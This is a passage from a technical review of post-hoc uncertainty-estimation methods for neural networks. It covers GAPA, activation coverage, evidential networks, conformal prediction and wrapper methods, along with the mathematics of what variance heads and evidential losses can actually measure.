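Fitting GAPA to a classifier requires no labels. For regression, Bergna and colleagues add an output for label noise, which needs labels to train. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, fitting took 8 seconds and running the test set took 2.85 seconds. The AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.931, compared with 0.885 for the original network. A more elaborate Laplace method reached 0.928 but took 273 seconds on the test set.

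GAPA did less well on the quality of its probabilities. For a deeper CIFAR-10 classifier, its NLL was 0.230, better than the original network's 0.252 but worse than last-layer Laplace's 0.213. On handwritten digits, GAPA raised the NLL from 0.068 to 0.073 and the calibration error from 0.005 to 0.016, although accuracy stayed at 97.8%. GAPA guarantees that a classifier's raw scores stay the same, but the probabilities also depend on the variance it adds.

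In regression, GAPA had the lowest NLL on all three large data sets. On taxi data, for example, it lowered the NLL from 3.775 to 3.112. Some of this gain may come from the added noise output, since a better estimate of the total variance lowers the NLL whatever the source of that variance. The continuous ranked probability score, another measure of predicted distributions where lower is better, rose from 3.755 to 4.035 on the same data.

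Bergna and colleagues also attached GAPA to the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B. They stored the model's internal values on Wikipedia text and tested whether GAPA's variance could distinguish other Wikipedia passages from general web pages. With about a thousand or more cluster centres, GAPA did better than the entropy of the model's own outputs, even when the temperature for the entropy was tuned on the test data. Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance because its estimated curvature was close to zero.

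This test doesn't show that GAPA detected what the model had not learned because, as Bergna and colleagues note, the web pages were probably unfamiliar only in comparison with the stored Wikipedia text, not to the language model itself. A user who doesn't have the original training data faces the same problem, since the score depends on which examples the user stores.

### Neural activation coverage

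Neural activation coverage also compares a network's internal values with those for familiar inputs, but it measures how common each value is. It was originally a method for classifiers, and *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) extends it to regression.

For each unit, the method multiplies the unit's output by a gradient that measures how strongly the unit moves the prediction away from the average prediction, then maps the product to a value between 0 and 1. In a network with one output, the distance from the average is the gap between the prediction and the mean output on familiar data, divided by the standard deviation. The method computes these values for a set of familiar inputs and builds a histogram for each unit.

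For a new input, the method looks up how common each unit's value is, caps the result at a limit r and divides by r, so that a score of 1 means fully familiar. It averages the scores within each layer and adds up these averages. The uncertainty is one divided by the total.

Suppose a layer has two units and r is 2. For a familiar input, the units' values have densities of 3 and 2.5 in their histograms, so both units score 1 and the uncertainty is 1. For a less familiar input, the densities are 3 and 0.2, so the units score 1 and 0.1, their average is 0.55 and the uncertainty is about 1.8. Since each unit has its own histogram, the method can miss an unusual combination of values that are each common on their own.

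The method needs familiar inputs but not their labels. Each prediction requires one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Franke and colleagues compared it with an ensemble of ten networks and with ten dropout passes on ten standard regression data sets. To create unfamiliar inputs, they shifted every feature by about four standard deviations. The coverage score had the highest correlation with unfamiliarity on six of the ten data sets. However, they had chosen its settings using artificial inputs of the same kind, so it might do worse on a shift that the user didn't anticipate.

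On ordinary test data, the coverage score correlated least with the squared error in seven of the ten sets. Franke and colleagues see this as a sign that the score responds specifically to unfamiliar inputs. The result also makes the score a poor choice for selective prediction on familiar data, because withholding the answers with the highest scores would remove few of the large errors.

### The Evidential Transformation Network

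A user without the original training data can still add a small trained module to a classifier. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs the classifier's raw scores, the features from its last hidden layer and a small labelled data set. The module turns the raw scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities.

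A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter per class. The average probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means a narrower distribution. For example, the parameters (8, 2) and (80, 20) both give average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the standard deviation of the first probability is 0.12 with (8, 2) and 0.04 with (80, 20). Two inputs can therefore have the same predicted probabilities but different amounts of uncertainty about those probabilities.

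Ordinary training doesn't determine the total of the Dirichlet parameters. If a classifier's raw scores are 4 and 2, adding 100 to both leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. But if the Dirichlet parameters were the raw scores plus 1, their total would jump from 8 to 208. Chun and colleagues prove that a classifier's loss can approach zero whether the total stays finite or grows without limit. They therefore train their module to choose a suitable scale for each input.

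If z is the list of raw scores, the Dirichlet parameters are

α = softplus(A·z) + b, with softplus(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ).

The softplus function keeps the parameters positive. The module predicts a distribution for the positive scale A from the features, while b is a constant learned in training. With scores of 4 and 2 and b = 1, a scale of 1 gives parameters of about 5 and 3. A scale of 5 gives about 21 and 11, which makes the distribution much narrower. The top class stays the same unless b differs enough between classes to reverse the order.

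Chun and colleagues draw several values of A for each input and average the results. Using more than ten draws improved the results only slightly. The base network runs only once because each draw just rescales its scores. They train the module by pushing the Dirichlet distribution towards a narrow one centred on the correct class. Theorists object to this kind of training because the labels don't show how wide the distribution should be.

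The experiments used 2,500 labelled pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Chun and colleagues reported the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on the proportion of positive examples, which is also the score of a random ranking. On CIFAR-10, the module scored 85.2 when it used the spread of the Dirichlet distribution to distinguish familiar pictures from pictures of house numbers. The Laplace approximation scored 75.7 on the same measure.

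On ImageNet, Laplace did better than the module at this task on all three sets of unfamiliar pictures. On one set of difficult photographs, Laplace scored 96.4 and the module 94.0, while a random ranking would score about 84. However, the Laplace version's accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 79.6% for the network with the module.

Several of the comparisons are less informative than they look. The ensemble was a very weak baseline on ImageNet, with an accuracy of only 27%. Chun and colleagues attribute accuracy losses among the baselines mainly to the small data set used for adaptation. Their table also gives Laplace a score of 0.13 for identifying correct ImageNet predictions. This figure can't be right as stated, because even the worst possible ranking would score about 48 at an accuracy of 69.8%.

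A fairer comparison is with static scaling, which, like temperature scaling, uses the same constant for every input. On ImageNet, static scaling was slightly better than the module at identifying correct predictions from the highest class probability, but about 21.5% worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures from the spread. Choosing a scale for each input therefore seems to help more with detecting unfamiliar inputs than with detecting ordinary mistakes.

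The results for language models were also mixed. Chun and colleagues adapted Llama-3.1-8B to multiple-choice questions and tested whether the spread could identify questions from other subjects. With a model trained on one question set, the module scored 89.8 and the next best method 83.7. With a model trained on a different set, dropout scored 96.3 and the module 94.5, but dropout requires running the network many times.

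### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into a range or set of answers with a stated coverage. It needs only labelled examples held out from training, not access to the model's internals. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

The user first chooses a score that is high when an answer fits the prediction badly, such as the absolute error for distances. The user then computes the score for n labelled calibration examples. If c is the desired coverage, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)c rounded up. The predicted range for a new input contains every answer with a score at or below the threshold.

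Suppose the errors on nine calibration photographs, in metres, are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2. For 80% coverage, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest error, 0.7. If the network predicts 3.1 metres for a new photograph, the interval runs from 2.4 to 3.8 metres. For 90% coverage, k is 9, the threshold is 1.2 and the interval runs from 1.9 to 4.3 metres. For 95% coverage, k is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. A finite interval with 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration examples.

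The 90% figure comes from comparing the new photograph's unknown error with the nine known errors. If all ten photographs come from the same source in no particular order, each error is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has a one in ten chance. Otherwise, the new error is no larger than the largest of the other nine, and the true distance falls inside the interval. This happens at least 90% of the time.

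This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the network. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) likewise states that the guarantee doesn't require the model to be correct, but does require calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the calibration photographs show kitchens and the new ones show streets, they aren't exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds.

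The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only nine examples, about one set in ten would produce intervals with a true coverage below 77%. With 500, which Angelopoulos and Bates suggest as an example, coverage typically varies by only about 1.3 percentage points.

The intervals can still fail to show which predictions are riskier. In the example, every photograph gets a margin of 0.7 metres for 80% coverage, whether it shows a kitchen or a featureless wall. As a remedy, Angelopoulos and Bates describe dividing each error by an estimated standard deviation before sorting. If the threshold is then 1.5, a picture with an estimated standard deviation of 0.2 metres gets a margin of 0.3 metres, and one with a standard deviation of 1 metre gets a margin of 1.5 metres. Split conformal prediction can thus correct the scale of another wrapper's risk score, but it can't improve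 a score that ranks inputs badly.

The guarantee also does not hold separately for each kind of input. If 80 of 100 pictures show kitchens and 20 show bathrooms, the intervals could reach 90% overall by containing the true distance for all the kitchens but only half the bathrooms. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data.

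### Other methods published as wrappers

Of the three other methods with "wrapper" in their names, only one works with an ordinary trained network. That method, from *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability* (Mena, Pujol and Vitrià, 2020), was designed for customers who use another company's classifier over the internet. It requires the input, the classifier's probabilities y and labelled examples from the customer's field. A small added network predicts a number β from the input, and the method uses βy as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

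Mena and colleagues tested the wrapper on product and film reviews, using classifiers they had trained on a different kind of review. In one test, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 82.4% when they rejected the 10% of reviews with the highest uncertainty, and to 93.6% when they rejected 30%. They state that rejecting 10% adds four to eight percentage points, but their table shows gains of 3.4 to 5.9 points across the four tests.

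Another problem is that the uncertainty formula takes the entropy of the average probabilities, and multiplying y by β doesn't change that average. If y is (0.8, 0.2), the average is (0.8, 0.2) whether β is 5 or 50. With enough random draws, the wrapper's entropy is therefore identical to the entropy of the classifier's original output. Mena and colleagues report that their score clearly beats that original entropy, but the formula as printed doesn't explain how it could.

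*Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that uses the outputs of an ensemble or a Bayesian neural network and needs no additional data or training. For each class, the method takes the lowest and highest probability that any member predicts. In the paper's example, three weather models put the probability of rain at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so the interval is 0.1 to 0.7. The method then considers every probability distribution that fits within the intervals. It reports the lowest entropy among them as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference between the highest and lowest entropy as epistemic uncertainty.

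With five networks trained on CIFAR-10, this epistemic score detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.896 for the ensemble's usual epistemic score. The ensemble's total uncertainty reached 0.948 without the wrapper. On ImageNet, the wrapper raised the epistemic score's AUROC only from 0.657 to 0.662. Each prediction requires running all the networks and then solving two optimisation problems to find the lowest and highest entropy.

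In *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification*, Sultana, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. They convert 5% of these distributions into belief functions, which assign probability to ranges of values instead of single values, and build a network whose weights are intervals. In a test on handwritten digits using networks with eight hidden units, the Bayesian network was 72.4% accurate. Wrapping reduced accuracy to 51.3%, and further training raised it to 91.0%.

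The epistemic wrapper is therefore not strictly post hoc. The extra training also explains the gain in accuracy, since an interval network that started from random weights reached 91.1%. The wrapped network was better than that network at recognising pictures of clothing as unfamiliar (AUROC 0.667 versus 0.533), but both scores are low for such an easy distinction.

### Access and risks covered

None of the eight methods reports all three of Capsa's risks. The table shows what each one needs and which risks it reports.

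| Method | Access to the model | Data needed | Representation bias | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | Features and last-layer weights | Training data | No | One constant, in regression | Yes |
| Gaussian Process Activations | Weights and internal values | Training inputs; also labels in regression | No | In regression, from an added output | Yes |
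| Neural activation coverage | Internal values and gradients | Familiar inputs | No | No | Only for unfamiliar inputs |
| Evidential Transformation Network | Features and raw class scores | Small labelled set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Split conformal prediction | Outputs | Labelled calibration set | No | Not separately | Not separately |
| Dirichlet wrapper | Class probabilities | Labelled examples from the new field | No | Yes | No |
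| Credal wrapper | Outputs of an ensemble or Bayesian network | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic wrapper | Weight distributions of a Bayesian network | Labelled training data | No | No | Yes |

All of these methods miss representation bias. Gaussian Process Activations come close to measuring it, because their variance depends on the distance to stored training inputs, but that distance doesn't show how common similar inputs are. If the training data include a thousand sunlit roads and five wet bends at dusk, and one cluster centre lies near the wet bends, a new wet bend gets a low variance even though such scenes are rare. Neural activation coverage counts how often values occur, but only for one unit at a time, whereas representation bias concerns rare combinations.

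## What mathematics says the added outputs can measure

Terms such as "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe what a wrapper's designers want an output to measure, but what it can measure depends on the training loss and on the numbers the output receives. Much of this follows from short calculations.

### The variance that minimises the loss

Mean and variance estimation (MVE) assumes that each label y comes from a bell curve with mean μ and variance v, so the label has probability density exp(−(y − μ)²/(2v))/√(2πv). Training looks for the μ and v that make the observed labels most probable, or equivalently minimise the negative logarithm of this density. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is

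L = ½ ln v + (y − μ)²/(2v).

For a fixed error r = y − μ, the derivative of the loss with respect to v is (v − r²)/(2v²). This is negative when v is below r² and positive when above, so the loss is lowest at v = r². For an error of 0.3 metres, the variance that minimises the loss is 0.09 square metres.

The head must give the same variance to all examples with the same features, and the best value is the mean of their squared errors. If their labels have true mean m and noise variance s², this average approaches s² + (m − μ)² as the number of examples grows. The head therefore learns the sum of the noise variance and the squared misfit, and the loss does not separate them.

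For classifiers, Capsa applies the noise to the raw class scores, because a classifier's error isn't a quantity like a distance in metres. In Lolla and colleagues' version, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each score, and the wrapper draws samples as mean + standard deviation × ε, where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Because all the randomness is in ε, the training program can still compute how the loss depends on the mean and the standard deviation. In the usual form of this method, the softmax turns each sample into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's average probability over the samples.

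Suppose the score for "shirt" is 2 higher than the score for "T-shirt", which makes the probability of "shirt" 0.88. If three noisy draws of this gap are 0, 2 and 4, the average probability is 0.79. The noise raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.24 when the label is "shirt" and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.55 when the label is "T-shirt". Adding noise therefore lowers the average loss if more than about 16% of such pictures are labelled "T-shirt".

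However, a gap of 1.31 with no noise also gives a probability of 0.79, and therefore the same loss. With two classes, the labels for one kind of picture determine only the average probability, and many combinations of mean and noise can produce that average. The predicted noise therefore depends partly on the network's design and on how training went.

### Misfit and memorised labels

A variance head learns the sum of noise and misfit, so it can output a positive variance even when the labels contain no noise. For example, the noise-free labels y = 1, 0 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1 lie exactly on the curve y = x². If a frozen base network predicts 2/3 everywhere, which is both the best constant and the best straight line, its errors are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. A flexible variance head then learns variances of 1/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Repeating the measurements would not change the labels or the variances,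 but a base network that could represent the curve would reduce the variances to zero.

With real data, misfit and noise are hard to tell apart. Lolla and colleagues found high predicted variance along the edges of objects in depth maps and attributed it to noisy labels, perhaps from the sensor or from motion. But distances also jump at edges, and a network that smooths over the jumps would have large errors there even with perfect labels.

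The opposite failure occurs when a network has memorised its training labels. Suppose the labels contain noise with a variance of 0.25 square metres and the network reproduces every label exactly. All the errors are zero, so the loss is ½ ln v, which keeps falling as v approaches zero. A head fitted on these data therefore outputs a noise variance near zero. If someone measures one of the training scenes again, the network's prediction contains the old noise and the new label contains fresh noise, so the expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 square metres.

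When a model partly memorises its training labels, its training error understates the noise in them. In ordinary linear regression with p weights and n labels, the expected mean squared error on the training data is s²(1 − p/n), where s² is the true noise variance, provided the model has the right form. With 400 weights and 1,000 labels, this is 40% below s².

Fitting the head on held-out examples corrects the underestimate but doesn't isolate the label noise. In the example with memorised labels, the head would learn a variance of about 0.5 for such scenes. This is the correct expected squared error for this network, but it is twice the variance of the label noise. This value can help a user decide how far to trust a prediction, but it would exaggerate the benefit of a better sensor.

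### Neglect of hard regions

Capsa trains the mean and the variance together, so the variance also affects how the network learns its predictions. The gradient of the MVE loss with respect to the prediction is (μ − y)/v. For an error of 1, this gradient is 100 when the variance is 0.01 but only 0.11 when the variance is 9.

In the three-point example, suppose the engineer unfreezes the constant prediction. At 2/3, with the best variances, the two outer points each pull the prediction up with strength 3, while the middle point pulls it down with strength 1.5. If the prediction rises to 0.9, the best variances become 0.01, 0.81 and 0.01. The total loss falls from −1.10 to −3.21, even though the mean squared error rises from 0.22 to 0.28. Further training moves the prediction towards 1, where it fits the outer points perfectly and the error at the middle point counts as noise.

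A flexible network could lower the loss further by fitting all the points, but training may not reach that solution. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022), Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a network on a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of 0.01. The network fitted the curve within 100,000 updates when trained with squared error, but still missed part of it after ten million updates with the MVE loss.

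The network first learned roughly a straight line, with a variance that matched the errors around it. Where the fit began to improve, the variance shrank, which gave those examples more influence and made the fit elsewhere lag further. Once the variance equals the squared error, an example with an error of size r has an influence of 1/r on the fit, so the examples with the largest errors have the least influence. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that this effect was equivalent to drawing examples from the worst region with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³ under uniform sampling.

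The loss gives less weight to noisy examples, which is sensible and routine in statistics, but it also gives less weight to hard examples. In a data set about how an object slides in response to an agent's actions, Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected examples were the most important, because they captured the physical interactions.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by v^β and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient with respect to the prediction becomes (μ − y)/v^(1−β). The table shows the size of this gradient for an error of 1.

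| β | Pull at variance 0.01 | Pull at variance 9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary MVE) | 100 | 0.11 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.33 | 30 |
| 1 (same pull as squared error) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

β-NLL's extra factor only rescales the gradient, so the best variance for a fixed error is still r². The rescaling makes a good prediction easier to learn, but the variance estimate still treats any remaining misfit as noise and omits noise the network has memorised.

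A higher β also makes worse use of the data when the noise is real. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance with variances of 0.01 and 9 square metres. Averaging the two readings with the weights for β = 0 gives a result with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres. With β = 0.5 it is 0.14 metres, and with β = 1, which weights both sensors equally, it is 1.50 metres.

Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. For the sliding object, this setting lowered the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 and improved the log-likelihood (the NLL with its sign reversed, so higher is better). For indoor depth, it lowered the error only from 0.3854 to 0.3789, while the log-likelihood fell from −4.52 to −7.50. For a wrapper whose purpose is to supply the variance, that small gain in accuracy does not justify the drop in log-likelihood.

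Plain squared error had the best accuracy, or was statistically indistinguishable from the best, on all 12 standard regression data sets, while β = 0.5 achieved this on 7. For the sliding object, however, squared error's typical error was 0.0068, slightly higher than with β = 0.5. Methods that also model uncertainty about the variance generally had better likelihoods than β-NLL, but one of them roughly doubled the training time. Training the prediction with squared error, freezing it and then fitting the variance avoids the gradient problem.

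### Inputs with the same features

A head that takes only the shared features as input must give the same score to any two inputs with the same features, regardless of the loss or the amount of training data. Let φ be the feature extractor and h any such head. If φ(a) = φ(b) for two inputs a and b, then h(φ(a)) = h(φ(b)). Researchers call it feature collapse when an extractor gives the same features to inputs that should have different scores.

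Suppose an extractor adds the brightness of two pixels. The inputs (1, 3) and (2, 2) both have the feature 4. If all the training inputs have two equal pixels, (1, 3) is unfamiliar, but no head can detect this from the number 4. Nearly equal features cause a similar problem. If a head's output changes by at most K per unit of distance between features, its outputs for two inputs can differ by at most K times the distance between their features.

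The face detector in the MIT notebook must give some different pictures the same features, because it reduces 12,288 pixel values to 512 numbers and no continuous function can do that without overlap. Much of this overlap is useful, since a face detector should ignore the wallpaper. However, training preserves only distinctions that lower the loss on the training data. If those data contain only indoor scenes, telling indoor scenes from streets doesn't lower the loss.

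Variance layers, last-layer Laplace and histograms of the features all give the same score to two inputs that have the same features. Ensembles of complete networks avoid this limit because each copy has its own feature extractor. Dropout inside the extractor can also produce different scores for two inputs whose features are the same when dropout is off.

One remedy is to build the extractor from layers that preserve distances. A residual layer outputs x + g(x), where g is the part with adjustable weights. If g changes by at most c times the change in its input, and c is less than 1, then for any two inputs a and b

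(1 − c)‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖(a + g(a)) − (b + g(b))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖a − b‖.

Different inputs therefore always have different outputs. With c = 0.5, one layer preserves at least half the distance, but ten layers guarantee only about a thousandth of it. A smaller c strengthens the guarantee and makes the network less flexible. The engineer has to enforce the limit on c during the original training, so this remedy isn't available for a finished network. Each layer also has to output as many numbers as it receives, which rules out the shrinking grids of the face detector. Pixel-by-pixel distance is also a crude measure of how much two images differ, since a slight camera movement can change more pixels than a distant pedestrian coming into view.

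Reconstructing the input avoids the limit in another way, because the score compares the decoder's output with the input. If a and b have the same features, the decoder returns the same picture for both, so at least one of them differs from that picture by at least half the distance between a and b. In the two-pixel example, a decoder that returns (2, 2) has an error of 0 for the familiar input and 1 for (1, 3). Reconstruction requires a decoder, which may be as large as the extractor. If the engineer trains both together, the extractor also has to retain details that are irrelevant to the original task, such as wallpaper.

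An added network can also use values from earlier layers, which may still contain information that the last layer discards. Chun and colleagues describe one such network, the Dirichlet Meta Model, which uses the internal values of every layer. It needs the original training data, and it grows with the number and width of those layers, so it can become impractical for large models.

### Evidential learning

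Evidential networks output a distribution over their predictions, such as a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, and use its width as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The approach is attractive because it needs only one network and one pass per input.

Ordinary classifiers can learn probabilities from labels because standard losses are lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines whether minimising a loss can train a network to predict a distribution over probabilities in the same way. The obstacle is that nobody can observe a sample of probabilities to compare with the predicted distribution. A coin, for example, has a single fixed probability of heads, and tosses only provide evidence about that probability.

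The simplest evidential loss draws a probability θ from the predicted distribution Q and averages the ordinary loss over the draws. For squared error and a label y of 0 or 1, the average is

E(y − θ)² = (y − θ̄)² + Var(θ),

where θ̄ is the mean of Q. Any spread in Q therefore increases the loss. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the best Q puts all its weight on 0.7, exactly as it would after 7 million heads in 10 million tosses. Bengs and colleagues prove the same result for convex losses in general, including the usual logarithmic loss.

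To prevent this, many evidential methods add a penalty with weight λ for moving Q away from a starting distribution, usually the uniform one. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived the Q that minimises the resulting loss. With the logarithmic loss and true class probabilities η, it is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

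α = 1 + η/λ.

The number of training examples doesn't appear in this formula because the loss includes the penalty once for every example, so the penalty grows as fast as the evidence. For a fair coin, η is 0.5 for each side, and the formula gives the following values.

| λ | Parameters | Standard deviation of the probability of heads | Aleatoric score (bits) | Epistemic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
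| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | (6, 6) | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | (51, 51) | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A fair coin has exactly 1 bit of noise, and no epistemic uncertainty should remain after unlimited tosses. But here both scores depend on λ, which the user chooses.

Standard Bayesian inference uses one uniform prior for the whole series of tosses, so the parameters are the number of heads plus 1 and the number of tails plus 1. Five heads in 10 tosses give (6, 6), and 500 heads in 1,000 tosses give (501, 501), with a standard deviation of 0.016. Setting λ to 0.1 thus amounts to assuming ten labels for every input. A user could set λ to one divided by the number of tosses, but most photographs have only one label, so the user would have to decide how many similar photographs to count as evidence. Bengs and colleagues point out that an external choice would again control the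 uncertainty.

Shen and colleagues identify an error in Bengs and colleagues' proofs for losses with a penalty. The proofs take the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to be zero, but it is minus infinity. Shen and colleagues' own derivation does not rely on this error.

The coin simulation by Bengs and colleagues is also weaker evidence than they suggest. They stress that uncertainty remains after 100,000 tosses when λ is large, but their table shows that it falls steadily as the tosses increase. The entropy is about 8.19 bits both for 100 tosses with λ = 1 and for 1,000 tosses with λ = 10, which fits a penalty applied once to the whole series rather than once per toss.

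Shen and colleagues also trained evidential networks on real data sets of increasing size. Test accuracy rose with more data, while the average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

Evidential regression, which Amini's group developed before Capsa, has a different problem. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as a method that averages over Q before computing the loss, so apart from the penalty, the loss depends only on the averaged distribution of the label. The network outputs a mean and three other numbers, α, β and ν. The noise variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is that divided by ν.

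For a given α, the averaged distribution depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 2, the choices β = 1, ν = 1 and β = 1.8, ν = 9 therefore give the same distribution and the same loss. The first choice gives noise and epistemic variances of 1 and 1, and the second gives 1.8 and 0.2. The labels can determine the total variance of 2, but how it is split between noise and epistemic variance depends on the penalty.

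Evidential learning has performed well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues note that this task needs only scores that rank one input above another. Shen and colleagues attribute the success to evidential training's close resemblance to an existing type of OOD detector. Both are designed to produce a large total score on familiar inputs and, if the training includes unfamiliar ones, a small total on those. On CIFAR-10, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 consistently improved detection. Shen and colleagues accept evidential methods for this purpose, but a user can't tell from such a score how far off a probability might be.

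Posterior Networks change the method by multiplying the estimated density of the features by the number of training examples, which seems to make the evidence grow with the data. But Shen and colleagues show that the training loss still has the same fixed target, and they found that density models can perform poorly even with a moderate number of features. Chun and colleagues list later variants that relax the starting distribution or take the density of the features into account at prediction time. Their own Evidential Transformation Network still trains towards a fixed target, so the width of the distribution it predicts doesn't measure how much evidence the model has either.

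Distillation gives the network a better target, the spread of predictions across several classifiers. Shen and colleagues train these classifiers on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread. This spread is observable, and it should shrink as more data bring the classifiers into agreement. Jürgens and colleagues likewise argue that evidential methods should estimate a reference distribution. Shen and colleagues' distilled network was among the best at OOD detection and selective prediction, especially on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It needs only one pass per input, but the user first has to train all the classifiers.

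### Whether the two uncertainties are well defined

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the spread of the training labels, the spread of the evaluation labels, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training data, or the current model's estimate of that remaining uncertainty.

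These quantities differ even in the three-point example. The labels have no spread at any x, but a model that can only predict a constant would still have errors after unlimited data. The errors are irreducible in that sense, but they aren't noise, and a more flexible model would eliminate them.

The usual epistemic score for ensembles is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe it as an estimate of how much the model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and show that it can be very inaccurate when data are scarce. Suppose every network in an ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 after training on a few examples. The networks agree, so the epistemic score is zero and the entire 1 bit of uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If more data would move every network to 0.99, the uncertainty would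 fall to 0.08 bits, so 92% of it was reducible. The epistemic and aleatoric scores are both estimates from the same limited data, which may help explain why they often rise and fall together in experiments.

This epistemic score can be useful even though it is inaccurate. In experiments on choosing which examples to label next, it led to better models than total entropy did, although total entropy estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty better. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that the score is closer to how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the model's weights, which matters more when someone collects labels a few at a time.

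One proposal defines uncertainty through a decision and its loss, as the expected loss of the best action given the model's beliefs. For squared error this is the variance, and for logarithmic loss it is the entropy. Other losses can change which predictions count as more uncertain. Suppose a car's loss is 1 if it brakes for no reason and 100 if it fails to brake for an obstacle. If the probability of an obstacle is 0.5, the best action is to brake, with an expected loss of 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, braking is still best, but the expected loss rises to 0.9, even though the entropy is lower than at 0.5.

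The reducible part is the expected fall in this uncertainty as new data arrive. It depends on the loss, the learning procedure and the plan for collecting data. For example, more photographs of kitchens may do little to improve predictions about streets. A particular batch of data can also raise the uncertainty, for instance by contradicting what the model had learned. An exact split into reducible and irreducible parts would require unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the fall for a finite amount.

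They also treat a model's uncertainty as separate from its performance, which can be judged only with outside evidence. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) instead includes the comparison with outside evidence in the risk itself, as a bias term alongside variance and entropy terms. The decomposition of squared error shows which terms need that evidence. In the earlier example, where three networks predict 2, 4 and 6 metres, a wrapper can compute the variance of 2.67 from the predictions alone. If the object is 12 metres away, the squared bias is (12 − 4)² = 64, but computing it requires the true distance.

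The distinction may still be worth keeping. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50% or may estimate it at 20% from very little data. A single probability can't show how well founded the estimate is. The source of the uncertainty matters to someone who can collect more data before deciding, though it may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. Bickford Smith and colleagues also consider the distinction useful for choosing training data and comparing models, as long as researchers specify which new data they mean. To test a claim that a depth network's uncertainty about streets is reducible, for example, an engineer could add a thousand labelled street photographs to the training set and measure how far the uncertainty falls.

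## Experiments with known noise and known gaps in the data

An experimenter who creates a data set can add noise to the labels in one region and leave out examples in another. The aleatoric score should then rise in the noisy region, and the epistemic score should rise where examples are missing. Because the experimenter knows how much noise there is, this test comes closer than the usual substitutes to comparing a score with the true uncertainty. Each score also has to stay low where only the other should rise, because otherwise a single score that responded to every kind of difficulty would pass both tests.

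### The cubic exercise

The introductory notebook from MIT Introduction to Deep Learning applies three of Capsa's wrappers to a simple curve. The text gives the curve as y = x³, but the code computes y = x³/6. The 2,000 training inputs lie between −4 and 4, and the 500 test inputs are evenly spaced from −6 to 6. The code adds noise to the training labels with a standard deviation of

σ(x) = 2 exp(−(x + 1)²) + 0.2.

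This is 2.2 at x = −1 and about 0.2 at x = 2. The test labels contain no noise.

The training inputs are densest at x = 2. About 460 of them lie within half a unit of it, compared with about 40 between −4 and −3, so the histogram's score should peak at 2. The variance layer's score should peak near −1, and disagreement within the ensemble should grow below −4 and above 4.

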